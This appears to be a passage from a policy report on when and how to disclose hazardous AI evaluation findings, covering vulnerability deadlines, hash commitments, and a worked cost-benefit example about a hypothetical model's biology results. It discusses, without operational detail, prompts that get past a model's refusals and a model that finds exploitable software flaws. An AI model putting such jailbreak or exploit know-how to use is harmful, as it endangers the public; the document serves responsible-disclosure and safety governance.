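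All of this evidence comes from a time when people found flaws slowly. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and to its knowledge the maintainers had fixed 629, or about one in eight. Volunteers run many of these projects. If every report had carried a 30-day deadline, most of the flaws would have become public before they were fixed. A deadline can get a vendor to assign engineers it already has, but it does much less to speed up a maintainer who has no time. Anthropic's policy therefore includes a step where it agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

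The disclosure deadline also starts to run only when the maintainer receives the report. Security firms working for Anthropic had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through that route. Some of the others are duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are still unreported because it lacks capacity. No deadline applies to those flaws, though an attacker could find them in the meantime.

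### Announcing a flaw without describing it

Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that the change is meant for companies that build on other people's components. A chip maker may have fixed its driver months before a phone maker includes the fix in an update, and the phone maker can now see early on that a vulnerability has been reported. Project Zero was still updating its list of reports in November 2026.

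Willis argues that such a notice gives attackers little help, since everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws. This argument applies only partly to AI evaluations. If CAISI announced that it had sent Aldermoor an urgent finding about Heron and biology, readers would learn something they could not have assumed, and some would start looking for the hazard. A notice that named only the developer and the deadline would be safer, and when the deadline came, outsiders could still ask what had happened.

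### Delays written into law

Researchers themselves set the periods described above. In two areas, legislators or regulators have decided how long someone may delay disclosing a security problem and who must agree to the delay.

A rule adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2023 requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response. It can delay disclosure only if the Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can add another 30, and then a final 60 in extraordinary circumstances if the risk is to national security. Any further delay needs an order from the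 SEC.

At least two companies have delayed disclosure with the Justice Department's approval. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call records of nearly all its mobile customers. The department approved a delay in May and another in June, and AT&T disclosed the theft on 12 July, 84 days after learning of it. F5, which makes networking equipment, learned on 9 August 2025 that hackers working for a foreign state had taken some of its source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. It disclosed the theft on 15 October, after a delay approved in September. This delay worked as intended, because F5 released fixes at the same time as the warning.

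The SEC rule covers incidents, such as the theft of a model, but not what a company learns by testing a model. Its design is still useful because an official outside the company decides whether disclosure can be delayed, each delay is short, and each extension is harder to get than the last.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required a manufacturer that learns of attackers using a flaw in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

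The national team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. It can delay this on cybersecurity grounds for as long as is strictly necessary, for instance while a researcher and the manufacturer coordinate disclosure. In the most sensitive cases, even ENISA at first learns only that a notification was made and that security concerns apply, along with general information about the product and the type of attack. These powers have applied for less than three months, and no figures on their use appear to be public yet.

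These limits address a criticism of the draft law. In October 2023, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that rapid reporting would give many government bodies a running list of unfixed flaws, which spies could steal or governments could use for surveillance. A central file of hazardous AI findings would attract the same spies and governments. The Act will rarely apply to such findings, because a model's knowledge of biology is not a computer security flaw.

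### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of both Claude Mythos Preview and the details of the flaws the model had found. According to Carlini and colleagues, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic first gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could start repairing important software before similar models became widely available.

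Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview restricted for as long as it liked, but the head start this delay provided would end once another company released an equally capable model. No one could announce that date in advance, so defenders outside the programme didn't know how long they had to prepare.

Glasswing's partners initially had to keep their findings inside the programme, although a flaw that one partner found might affect thousands of organisations outside it. In May, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic began telling partners that they could share findings, tools and advice with regulators, open-source maintainers and even the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure standards. The original rule was better at keeping flaws secret, but it also withheld information from people who could have written fixes.

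When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. The company therefore withheld nearly all the evidence for its claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. It acknowledged that this made some of its claims hard to verify and offered a partial substitute for the evidence.

### Proving that a finding existed

The substitute was a cryptographic commitment, which lets someone prove later that they had a particular document on a particular date. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing even one comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to write a second file that produces the same string.

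Suppose Aldermoor finds on 2 March that Heron correctly answered 19 of 20 questions on a sensitive laboratory skill. It writes this in a file and publishes only the file's hash, say "9f3a…c71e". In September, after improving Heron's safeguards, it publishes the file. Anyone can then hash the file and compare the result with the string from March. A match shows that Aldermoor had written exactly those words by then, because changing 19 to 14 would have produced a different hash.

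The match doesn't show that Heron scored 19, because Aldermoor may have marked the answers wrongly or invented them. Carlini and colleagues likewise note that the files behind their own hashes could be empty.

If the file contains only "Heron scored 19 out of 20", a reader can find the score by hashing all 21 possible versions of the sentence and seeing which one matches, so Aldermoor must add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Aldermoor could cheat by committing to two files, one that puts Heron above the threshold and one that puts it below, and later revealing whichever suits it. A public list of every commitment makes this harder, because readers can see that the other was never opened.

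Anthropic keeps such a list for software flaws. By November it had 7,349 entries. At first an entry shows only a hash and a date. Once the maintainer has the report, the entry also shows the flaw's status and severity ratings. When the disclosure period ends, it also shows the project and the type of flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains how to check a published finding against its hash, and promises that hashes will stay on the list permanently, even if the company withdraws a finding.

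Anthropic warns that a hash's "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider should therefore trust only the date on which someone else saw or saved the hash.

A public list also lets outsiders notice missed deadlines. About three weeks after the list went online, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication and 168 more due within a month. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but anyone could repeat the count. Anthropic has since published details of dozens of findings, which shows that the process is running but not that it has met every deadline.

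No developer appears to have published a hash of a withheld biological evaluation. Publishing one would take almost no effort and would be especially useful when a company releases one version of a report and withholds another, as Anthropic did with its August risk report. If the company later released the withheld version, readers could use the hash to confirm that nobody had edited it since the hash was published.

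A more ambitious method, the zero-knowledge proof, can support the content of a claim by convincing a reader that secret information passes a stated test without revealing that information. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that a future quantum computer would need far fewer resources than people had thought to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and many other systems. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes how the team withheld the design behind the estimate and published a zero-knowledge proof instead. The test was a program that checked that the secret design gave correct answers on 9,024 random inputs and stayed within the stated limits.

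Two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) announced a better result than Google's, which was deliberately false. The security company had used mistakes in Google's checking program to produce a proof that passed verification. Google corrected the program, and its scientific claim still held. Trail of Bits could find the mistakes only because Google had published the program. Publishing it therefore made Google's claim about its secret design more trustworthy.

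For Heron, a proof of this kind could show that a secret set of answers scores 52 out of 80 against a secret key, but not that the questions measure anything dangerous or that a person in a laboratory succeeded because of Heron's advice. Readers would still need a reviewer to check those two claims.

### A clearinghouse for software flaws

When several AI companies search the same software, they may send a maintainer the same flaw several times or publish on conflicting dates. Executive Order 14409 tried to deal with this in June 2026. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with other agencies, and with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that chose to take part. Its job is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, decide which to fix first and help distribute the fixes.

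The order sets no deadline for publishing a flaw and no rule on who may see it before it is fixed. Those omissions matter because the NSA, which the Treasury must consult, both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it may sometimes prefer that a flaw stay unfixed. A company could protect itself by attaching its own deadline to everything it submits.

By default, Project Zero refuses to share reports with third parties, even organisations that a flaw affects, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A clearinghouse that held only the project's name, the date and the severity could prevent most of the duplication without collecting the dangerous details.

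### The cryptography statement of 5 December

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms affected. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have not announced when they will release these details. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

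The statement followed a confusing week, which *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reconstructs. On Monday Anthropic announced a different result, a theoretical attack on some of the newer algorithms. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday the NSA called for a faster move to those newer algorithms, citing private disclosures from AI companies. In a separate statement that day, quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the government said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged while shares in security companies soared.

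Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, blames much of the alarm about the discovery on the lack of details. Neither the companies nor the government had said whether it merely weakened some mathematical assumptions or broke an algorithm completely. Without those details, people online predicted that banks and large parts of the internet would be exposed within days or weeks.

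The case for withholding the details is nevertheless strong. Operators can protect themselves by moving to the newer algorithms without understanding the weakness. That advice is the same for almost everyone, whereas a hospital deciding whether to install an update needs to know what the update repairs. An attacker who knew which algorithm to study would also save a great deal of effort.

The secrecy makes it harder to decide which encryption to replace first. A bank with several kinds can't tell which is weakest, and may spend its first six months replacing the wrong one. Outsiders also can't judge the claim, and have to rely on the companies and the officials they briefed.

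CERT/CC's exceptions would support publishing sooner because the threat is serious, but also waiting because the remedy requires changes to standards and equipment worldwide. The closest precedent is probably Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors. Project Zero allowed 216 days for them instead of 90, and the companies involved still had to publish six days early, in January 2018, because outsiders had begun to work out the flaws. Anyone who plans a delay should therefore write the public warning on the first day, so that it is ready if the secret gets out.

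Two companies found the new weaknesses independently within months, so others may well do the same. The companies also note that American laboratories are not the only ones. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but they have not committed to publishing then. Some danger would remain even after the move. If the weakness affects encryption, a spy who recorded messages in 2026 could use the published method to read them in 2030.

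Anthropic does not keep every finding secret. In July it published an improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that Mythos Preview had analysed. HAWK was a candidate for a future standard and few people relied on it, so early publication helped keep a weak design out of use.

### When there is nothing to patch

A disclosure deadline for a software flaw threatens the vendor with embarrassment unless it fixes the flaw, which it is able to do. Aldermoor could likewise respond if someone found a prompt that defeats the safeguards of a model on its own servers, but it could not fix copies of Heron that people had already downloaded. For knowledge of biology, there may be no equivalent of a fix.

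When a vendor says it won't fix a reported flaw, Project Zero publishes the details, partly to make vendors think carefully before dismissing a report. That rule would do harm if Aldermoor said it could not repair the downloaded copies of Heron, because publishing the transcripts would help attackers and put pressure on nobody.

Other people may still be able to reduce the danger. Suppliers of DNA screening software improved their products before Wittmann and colleagues published their study of protein design tools. In 2013, researchers withheld the sequence of a supposedly new botulinum toxin, citing the lack of a treatment. In both cases, a defence separate from the hazard itself ended or eased the danger. Publication of an AI finding can likewise be delayed until a defence of this kind is ready.

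| Finding | What could reduce the danger | What could end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that defeats the safeguards of a hosted model | The developer repairs or withdraws the model | 30 days after the repair, if the prompt also fails on other leading models |
| A weakness in widely used cryptography | Operators move to other algorithms | Critical systems have moved, and officials have considered the risk to recorded messages |
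| A dangerous ability in a downloadable model | Outside defences, such as DNA screening or better network security | A fixed date for the conclusion; for details, evidence that the defences work |
| A biological method with no countermeasure | A vaccine, a treatment or better detection | A tested countermeasure; until then, regular review |

Independent publication could also end the delay. Anthropic's policy allows it to shorten its 30-day wait after a fix if details of the flaw are already public. The test must be stricter for biology, because Aldermoor's marked transcript would still show an attacker which of many published answers was right. The delay should end only if the verified answer is available, and a developer should not be able to meet that condition by releasing its own model.

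Evidence of active misuse shortens the disclosure deadline for a software flaw to seven days because users can install a fix or switch off the affected software. By contrast, if somebody were trying to use Heron's advice to make a pathogen, police and health agencies would need the transcript within hours, but publishing it would not give the public a fix to install.

Deadlines are still useful in these cases if they apply to the right layer of the record. Aldermoor could publish a hash on the day of the finding and tell CAISI within a week. It could publish the conclusion after 45 days, perhaps without naming the branch of biology, and the prompts once they no longer worked on any leading model. The transcripts would stay secret for a year at a time. An outside body would have to approve each renewal and would require stronger reasons every time, much as the SEC rule does.

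The hardest choice is what should happen if a review date passes and nobody acts. In software, the details become public, and that threat makes the deadline effective. If the details included a method for making a pathogen, the same rule could let a clerical oversight cause irreversible harm. It would be safer to keep the transcripts secret and automatically publish a notice that Aldermoor had missed its review. The notice would still damage the company's reputation, but it would not endanger the public.

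## Choosing what to publish, restrict or delay

Aldermoor can publish a page from Heron's evaluation record, redact it, show it to selected readers or hold it back for a year. Each option has drawbacks, and to choose among them Aldermoor has to judge whether attackers or everyone else would gain more from the page.

### Attackers and defenders

An attacker benefits from a publication only if they lacked the information and can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, conclude that people of middling ability gain most, because they can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. Defenders gain if they did not already know of the finding, a defence exists, and they can spread it easily.

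Disclosing a software flaw usually helps defenders, because vendors can often fix it quickly and send out the fix automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. Disclosure helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, because knowing how to design a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

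Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Their paper dates from a time when fake text was a leading worry, and evaluation records are more varied. A transcript of Heron breaking into a network is similar to a software flaw report, while a transcript about pathogens is closer to the lock or the centrifuge.

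Even in biology, publication can help defenders. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, raising fears that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, note that some experts welcomed the mousepox paper because it showed that a vaccine might not be enough and prompted work on drugs. But Lewis and colleagues would require a stronger reason to publish this finding than to publish the botulinum toxin sequence, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation.

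### The comparison as a formula

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out benefits unrelated to security. Two of those matter for an evaluation record: outsiders can correct mistakes, and they can hold the developer to account. With these added, releasing an item does more good than harm if

*p* × *H* < *D* + *E* + *A*

Here *p* is the added chance that someone causes harm because of the release, and *H* is the size of that harm. *D* is the value of better defence, *E* the value of correcting errors, and *A* the value of accountability. Aldermoor can estimate *p* by multiplying the chance that someone tries to use the item, the chance that they would otherwise lack it, and the amount by which it raises their chance of success.

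The numbers in this example are invented. Aldermoor is considering whether to publish a prompt that gets past Heron's refusals on biology. It guesses there is a 2% chance that someone will try to misuse the prompt within a year, and a 50% chance that this person would not otherwise have found an equally good one. The prompt would raise their chance of success by one percentage point. That makes *p* 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If a successful attack did $10 billion of harm, the expected added harm would be $1 million. Aldermoor values the benefits of publishing at $600,000: $300,000 for defence, $200,000 for error correction and $100,000 for accountability. The expected harm would therefore exceed the benefits by $400,000.

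| Situation | Chance of an attempt | Chance the attacker would otherwise lack the prompt | Added chance of success (percentage points) | Expected added harm | Benefits | Net value of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 2% | 50% | 1 | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | −$400,000 |
| The prompt is already public | 2% | 5% | 1 | $100,000 | $300,000 | +$200,000 |
| A fix works | 2% | 50% | 0.05 | $50,000 | $400,000 | +$350,000 |
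| Likely attackers are experts who could rediscover it | 2% | 10% | 1 | $200,000 | $600,000 | +$400,000 |
| Experts could rediscover it, but likely attackers are novices | 5% | 80% | 0.5 | $2,000,000 | $600,000 | −$1,400,000 |

If the prompt is already public, publishing it again adds little danger and nothing to defence. Lewis and colleagues would judge a fact by how much it adds to what is widely available. Shevlane and Dafoe are stricter. They would ignore arguments that a paper adds little to the existing literature or that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what the whole field should decide. A sensible compromise is to count the prompt as public only if people can already easily find that same prompt in usable form.

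Deciding whether to publish is easier after a fix. The old prompt might still give attackers ideas for a new one, but that risk is small compared with the benefits.

The last two rows follow Lewis and colleagues' distinction about rediscovery. A few sophisticated attackers would probably make an easy discovery themselves, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. Many unsophisticated attackers would not, because even an easy step is an obstacle for them. "Anyone could find this" is therefore a good reason to publish only if the people likely to misuse the finding could find it themselves. AI models can also make rediscovery easier. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the weaknesses they found in cryptography, and Anthropic says both companies are strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help people develop new attacks of this kind.

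Aldermoor should do the same calculation for other ways of releasing the prompt. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring almost all the benefits of sharing an idea. Suppose giving the prompt privately to five other developers produced $350,000 of benefits and $50,000 of expected harm from leaks. In the original case, sharing it this way would be $300,000 better than telling nobody and $700,000 better than publishing. Aldermoor should therefore share the prompt privately now and publish it after the fix.

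### Which terms can Aldermoor estimate?

Aldermoor can measure several of these terms, at least roughly. It can search for the prompt online and test whether the fix works. To estimate how easily others would rediscover the prompt, it could give 20 outside testers a week with Heron and count how many find one that works as well. It could also run a trial with harmless tasks to get some idea of the added chance of success, and have a second team mark a sample of answers to see how common errors are.

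An agency deciding what to publish has no good way to estimate how many people want to carry out an attack, how bad the worst attack would be, or what accountability is worth in dollars. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, governments often classify the relevant data, particularly on how states use AI.

These gaps can change the answer. If the chance of an attempt were 0.2% instead of 2%, the expected harm would fall to $100,000, and Aldermoor should publish. If it were 20%, the harm would be $10 million. Nobody has enough evidence to choose confidently among these figures. The formula is more useful for comparing versions of the same document, because Aldermoor may be able to tell that a redacted version carries about a tenth of the risk without knowing the size of the risk.

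Some institutions use a scoring grid instead. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes one for RAND, a US research organisation. Researchers score likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, and the grid recommends full publication, publication without the hazardous parts, sharing with selected readers, or not doing the research at all. A grid is quick and makes people write down their reasons. But its designers acknowledge that it works badly for unlikely catastrophes, because it puts probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same band although one is a hundred times the other. Heron's prompt, at 1 in 10,000, is such a case. The designers suggest calculating the expected harm more directly for these cases.

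Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard usually calls for caution, since underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it. They add that information that clarifies how large a hazard is is very valuable. Aldermoor should therefore let a qualified outsider check a worrying transcript promptly, but be slow to publish it.

### When harmless pieces combine

A fact becomes more dangerous as attackers obtain the other facts they need, and the hardest one to discover is the most dangerous to release. Suppose a harmful procedure has four steps, and Heron's transcripts contain five different answers for each step, only one of them correct. Someone who could test only the complete procedure would face 625 possible combinations (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). A list of the answers that the markers accepted would reduce these to one. The list might look harmless to a reviewer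 who had never seen the transcripts.

This is especially likely to go wrong when several organisations hold parts of the record. Aldermoor might publish lightly edited transcripts in March and CAISI might publish results for each question in June, each having checked only its own document. The order also matters, because if CAISI published first, Aldermoor might have to withhold transcripts it could otherwise have released. One organisation should therefore keep a confidential register of what everyone has released or plans to release about a test. That organisation should give priority to the items outsiders need most, usually the conclusion and the total scores.

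Aldermoor could then take each item through the same steps:

1. Search for the item, and check whether Aldermoor's version adds anything, such as confirmation that an answer is right.
2. Warn the people who can reduce the danger.
3. Compare full, redacted, restricted and delayed versions, using the same guesses about attackers for each.
4. Check the chosen version against the register.
5. Record the reason for withholding anything, and set a date to reconsider.

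### Applying this to the five layers

The table gives starting points for a biological evaluation. A particular result could justify an exception.

| Layer | Publish | Show to selected readers | What to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The finding, how certain it is and which users it covers | The specific threat, if the result is alarming | An alarming conclusion, for up to 45 days while defenders prepare |
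| Scores | Totals, sample sizes and margins of error, with safeguards on and off | Scores for each task | Task scores, until outside defences work |
| Method | Participants, model version and hours spent on elicitation | Prompts, tools and extra training | Prompts, until they fail on all leading models |
| Test items | One redacted sample, plus results on public tests | The questions, and the key for those checking the marking | Retired questions, until a reviewer clears them; no set date for the key |
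| Transcripts | How many exist and what an outside reviewer concluded | The full text, read on site by specialist evaluators | No automatic release; a review every year |

A published conclusion should tell people how serious the danger is and what to do about it. Caputo and colleagues quoted a US official who, after a week of vague warnings about encryption, assured people that they didn't need to hoard food.

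The amount of detail published should also depend on the claim. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer says its model *lacks* a dangerous ability. This makes sense because there is probably less hazardous information to withhold, and because a wrong claim could lead to the release of a dangerous model. Aldermoor's claim that Heron is below the threshold is of this kind.

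The scores should cover Heron with and without its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that either result alone can mislead. Heron might score low only because its safeguards are on, and could do more if someone got around them. A high score with them off doesn't show what ordinary users would get.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but says that methods that elicit *more* dangerous capabilities could be sensitive. Aldermoor can disclose that two engineers spent 60 hours improving Heron's answers without explaining their method. It can share more once it has fixed the weakness. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests a set period, such as 12 months, after which developers might share details of a vulnerability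 more widely, though that could be too short if people can still download the vulnerable model.

Using separate public and private sets of test items avoids part of the problem. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which follows Meta's safety framework, separates public tests from private ones that relate directly to harmful biological agents or stand in for them. Outsiders can repeat the public tests to see whether they get similar results. For private tests, a redacted example can still be informative. The sample question that McCaslin and colleagues offer as a model includes its difficulty relative to the rest of the test and the approximate length of each deleted passage.

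Selected readers need different levels of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure to evaluators. More detail helps them interpret results accurately but increases the security risk. Someone checking Aldermoor's statistics needs only anonymised results for each participant, while someone checking the marking needs the answers and the key.

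Aldermoor's public report might then contain:

- **Conclusion:** The trial neither establishes nor rules out that Heron doubles novices' success. It says nothing about trained microbiologists.
- **Scores:** 21 of 60 people succeeded with Heron and 12 of 60 without it, a ratio of 1.75 (95% confidence interval about 0.95 to 3.2). Heron answered 52 of the 80 written questions correctly.
- **Method:** Two weeks of harmless laboratory tasks, the exact version of Heron, which safeguards were on, and the time spent on elicitation.
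- **Test items:** One question with the hazardous words removed, and a note on whether it is typical.
- **Transcripts:** A count, a hash of the files, and a signed statement from an evaluator who has read them.
- **Limits:** Known errors, the result that would have changed the conclusion, the reason for each redaction, and the next review date.

This version replaces "Heron is below the threshold" with a less reassuring conclusion, and the added detail would be of little use to an attacker.

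### The case for openness

Secrecy lets mistakes go uncorrected and hides weak tests. Outsiders learned that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no" only because METR had access to the company's evidence. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the methods and results of many biological evaluations were very opaque, and doubted that information hazards fully explained this. The three model reports that Reed and colleagues examined all failed to meet seven of 23 reporting criteria. One of the seven is to state what result would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, and publishing that would give an attacker almost no information.

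Established companies can also benefit from secrecy. They exchange details with governments and one another, while a new company or a university has to design its own tests and can't easily challenge a standard it hasn't seen. Companies can also use "public safety" as an excuse for secrecy. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, as a warning about trusting companies' own safety evidence.

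Most of these complaints are about the conclusion, scores and general method, which Aldermoor can publish. An evaluator with full access can look for marking errors without putting the answer key online. This reply is less convincing when very few people have access. As Lewis and colleagues point out, withholding the botulinum toxin sequence also limited how many research groups could work on a treatment. Three evaluators with similar training could all miss the same mistake. The selected readers should therefore include at least one established critic of the developer, and developers should share harmless tests with newcomers.

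### The case for restriction

Aldermoor can publish a withheld transcript later, but it can't take back one that people have already copied. It also can't foresee every fact that someone might combine with the transcript.

AI strengthens both points, because a capable model can help a novice fill the gaps in a partial recipe. Atanda and colleagues report that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme in 2001 after reading Western biomedical publications, and that the group built a rudimentary laboratory. The planned large-scale attack never happened, but a similar group might get further today with the same papers and an AI model to explain them.

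Withholding information can also do irreversible harm. If nobody outside Aldermoor can see a marking error, the company might wrongly conclude that Heron is safe to offer for download, and it could never recall the downloaded copies. The argument about combinations can justify withholding almost anything, since any fact might complete a dangerous combination. People who rely on it should have to identify the other facts in the combination, at least to a confidential reviewer.

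AI also makes some information less worth withholding, because a model may be able to fill in the missing part of a recipe. This probably matters most for prompts, since an attacker can have a model write and try thousands of them. It matters less for answer keys and marked transcripts, which show which answers are right. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for those records and weakest for total scores.

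### Who should decide

| | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best but may lack biosecurity specialists | Severe, because the findings affect its sales and reputation | Hours or days | Usually none |
| Regulator | Uneven, but may have access to classified threat information | Political pressure, and a tendency to avoid blame | Weeks or months | Usually to a court |
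| Independent board | Can combine biology, computer security and statistics | Depends on who appoints and pays its members | Days or weeks if it has permanent staff | Only if its rules provide one |
| Court | Relies on expert witnesses | Usually the least | Months or years, except for emergency orders | To a higher court |

The developer has to make the first decision because it has the record and can act immediately, but it shouldn't make the final one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) observes that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress tests that reveal weak safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that one developer's policy lets the developer choose what to tell the government even when a model reaches a critical capability.

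A regulator is better placed to set general rules, such as which scores every developer must publish, but sending it the most dangerous files is riskier. An expert consulted by Atanda and colleagues warned that it is very hard to control where information goes once the government has it, even if officials share it only with people who need it.

An independent board could settle individual disputes, but it needs authority to do so. RAND's review board only advises the organisation's leaders, who make the decisions. That may be acceptable for a research institute, but Aldermoor has far more money at stake. The US biosecurity board that voted on the H5N1 papers is also advisory. Atanda and colleagues cite criticism that the government has rarely consulted the board, and that the board stopped helping with difficult experiments after the H5N1 controversy.

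Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose an arrangement for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information from the evaluators' reports, but the evaluators would control the rest of the text and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board of directors or another oversight body, and to the government if that failed. This protects the evaluators' findings better than a general right to redact, but someone must still decide whether a disputed redaction falls within the narrow right.

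An independent board could rule on disputed redactions. Aldermoor could withhold an item immediately but would have to send any disputed redaction to the board within ten working days. The board would read the item, consult the register and issue a binding decision, which either side could challenge before a judge in private. A US law that let the board forbid publication would face a serious free-speech challenge, so the board would work better as a check on what developers withhold.

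All four decision-makers have a reason to withhold too much. If an attacker used a page they had released, everyone would know whom to blame, but a mistake on a page they kept secret might never be discovered. The rules can correct for this by setting a different burden of proof for each layer. Anyone who wants to withhold a conclusion, a total score or the general method should have to show why publishing it is dangerous, while anyone who wants to publish answer keys or marked transcripts should have to show why that is safe.
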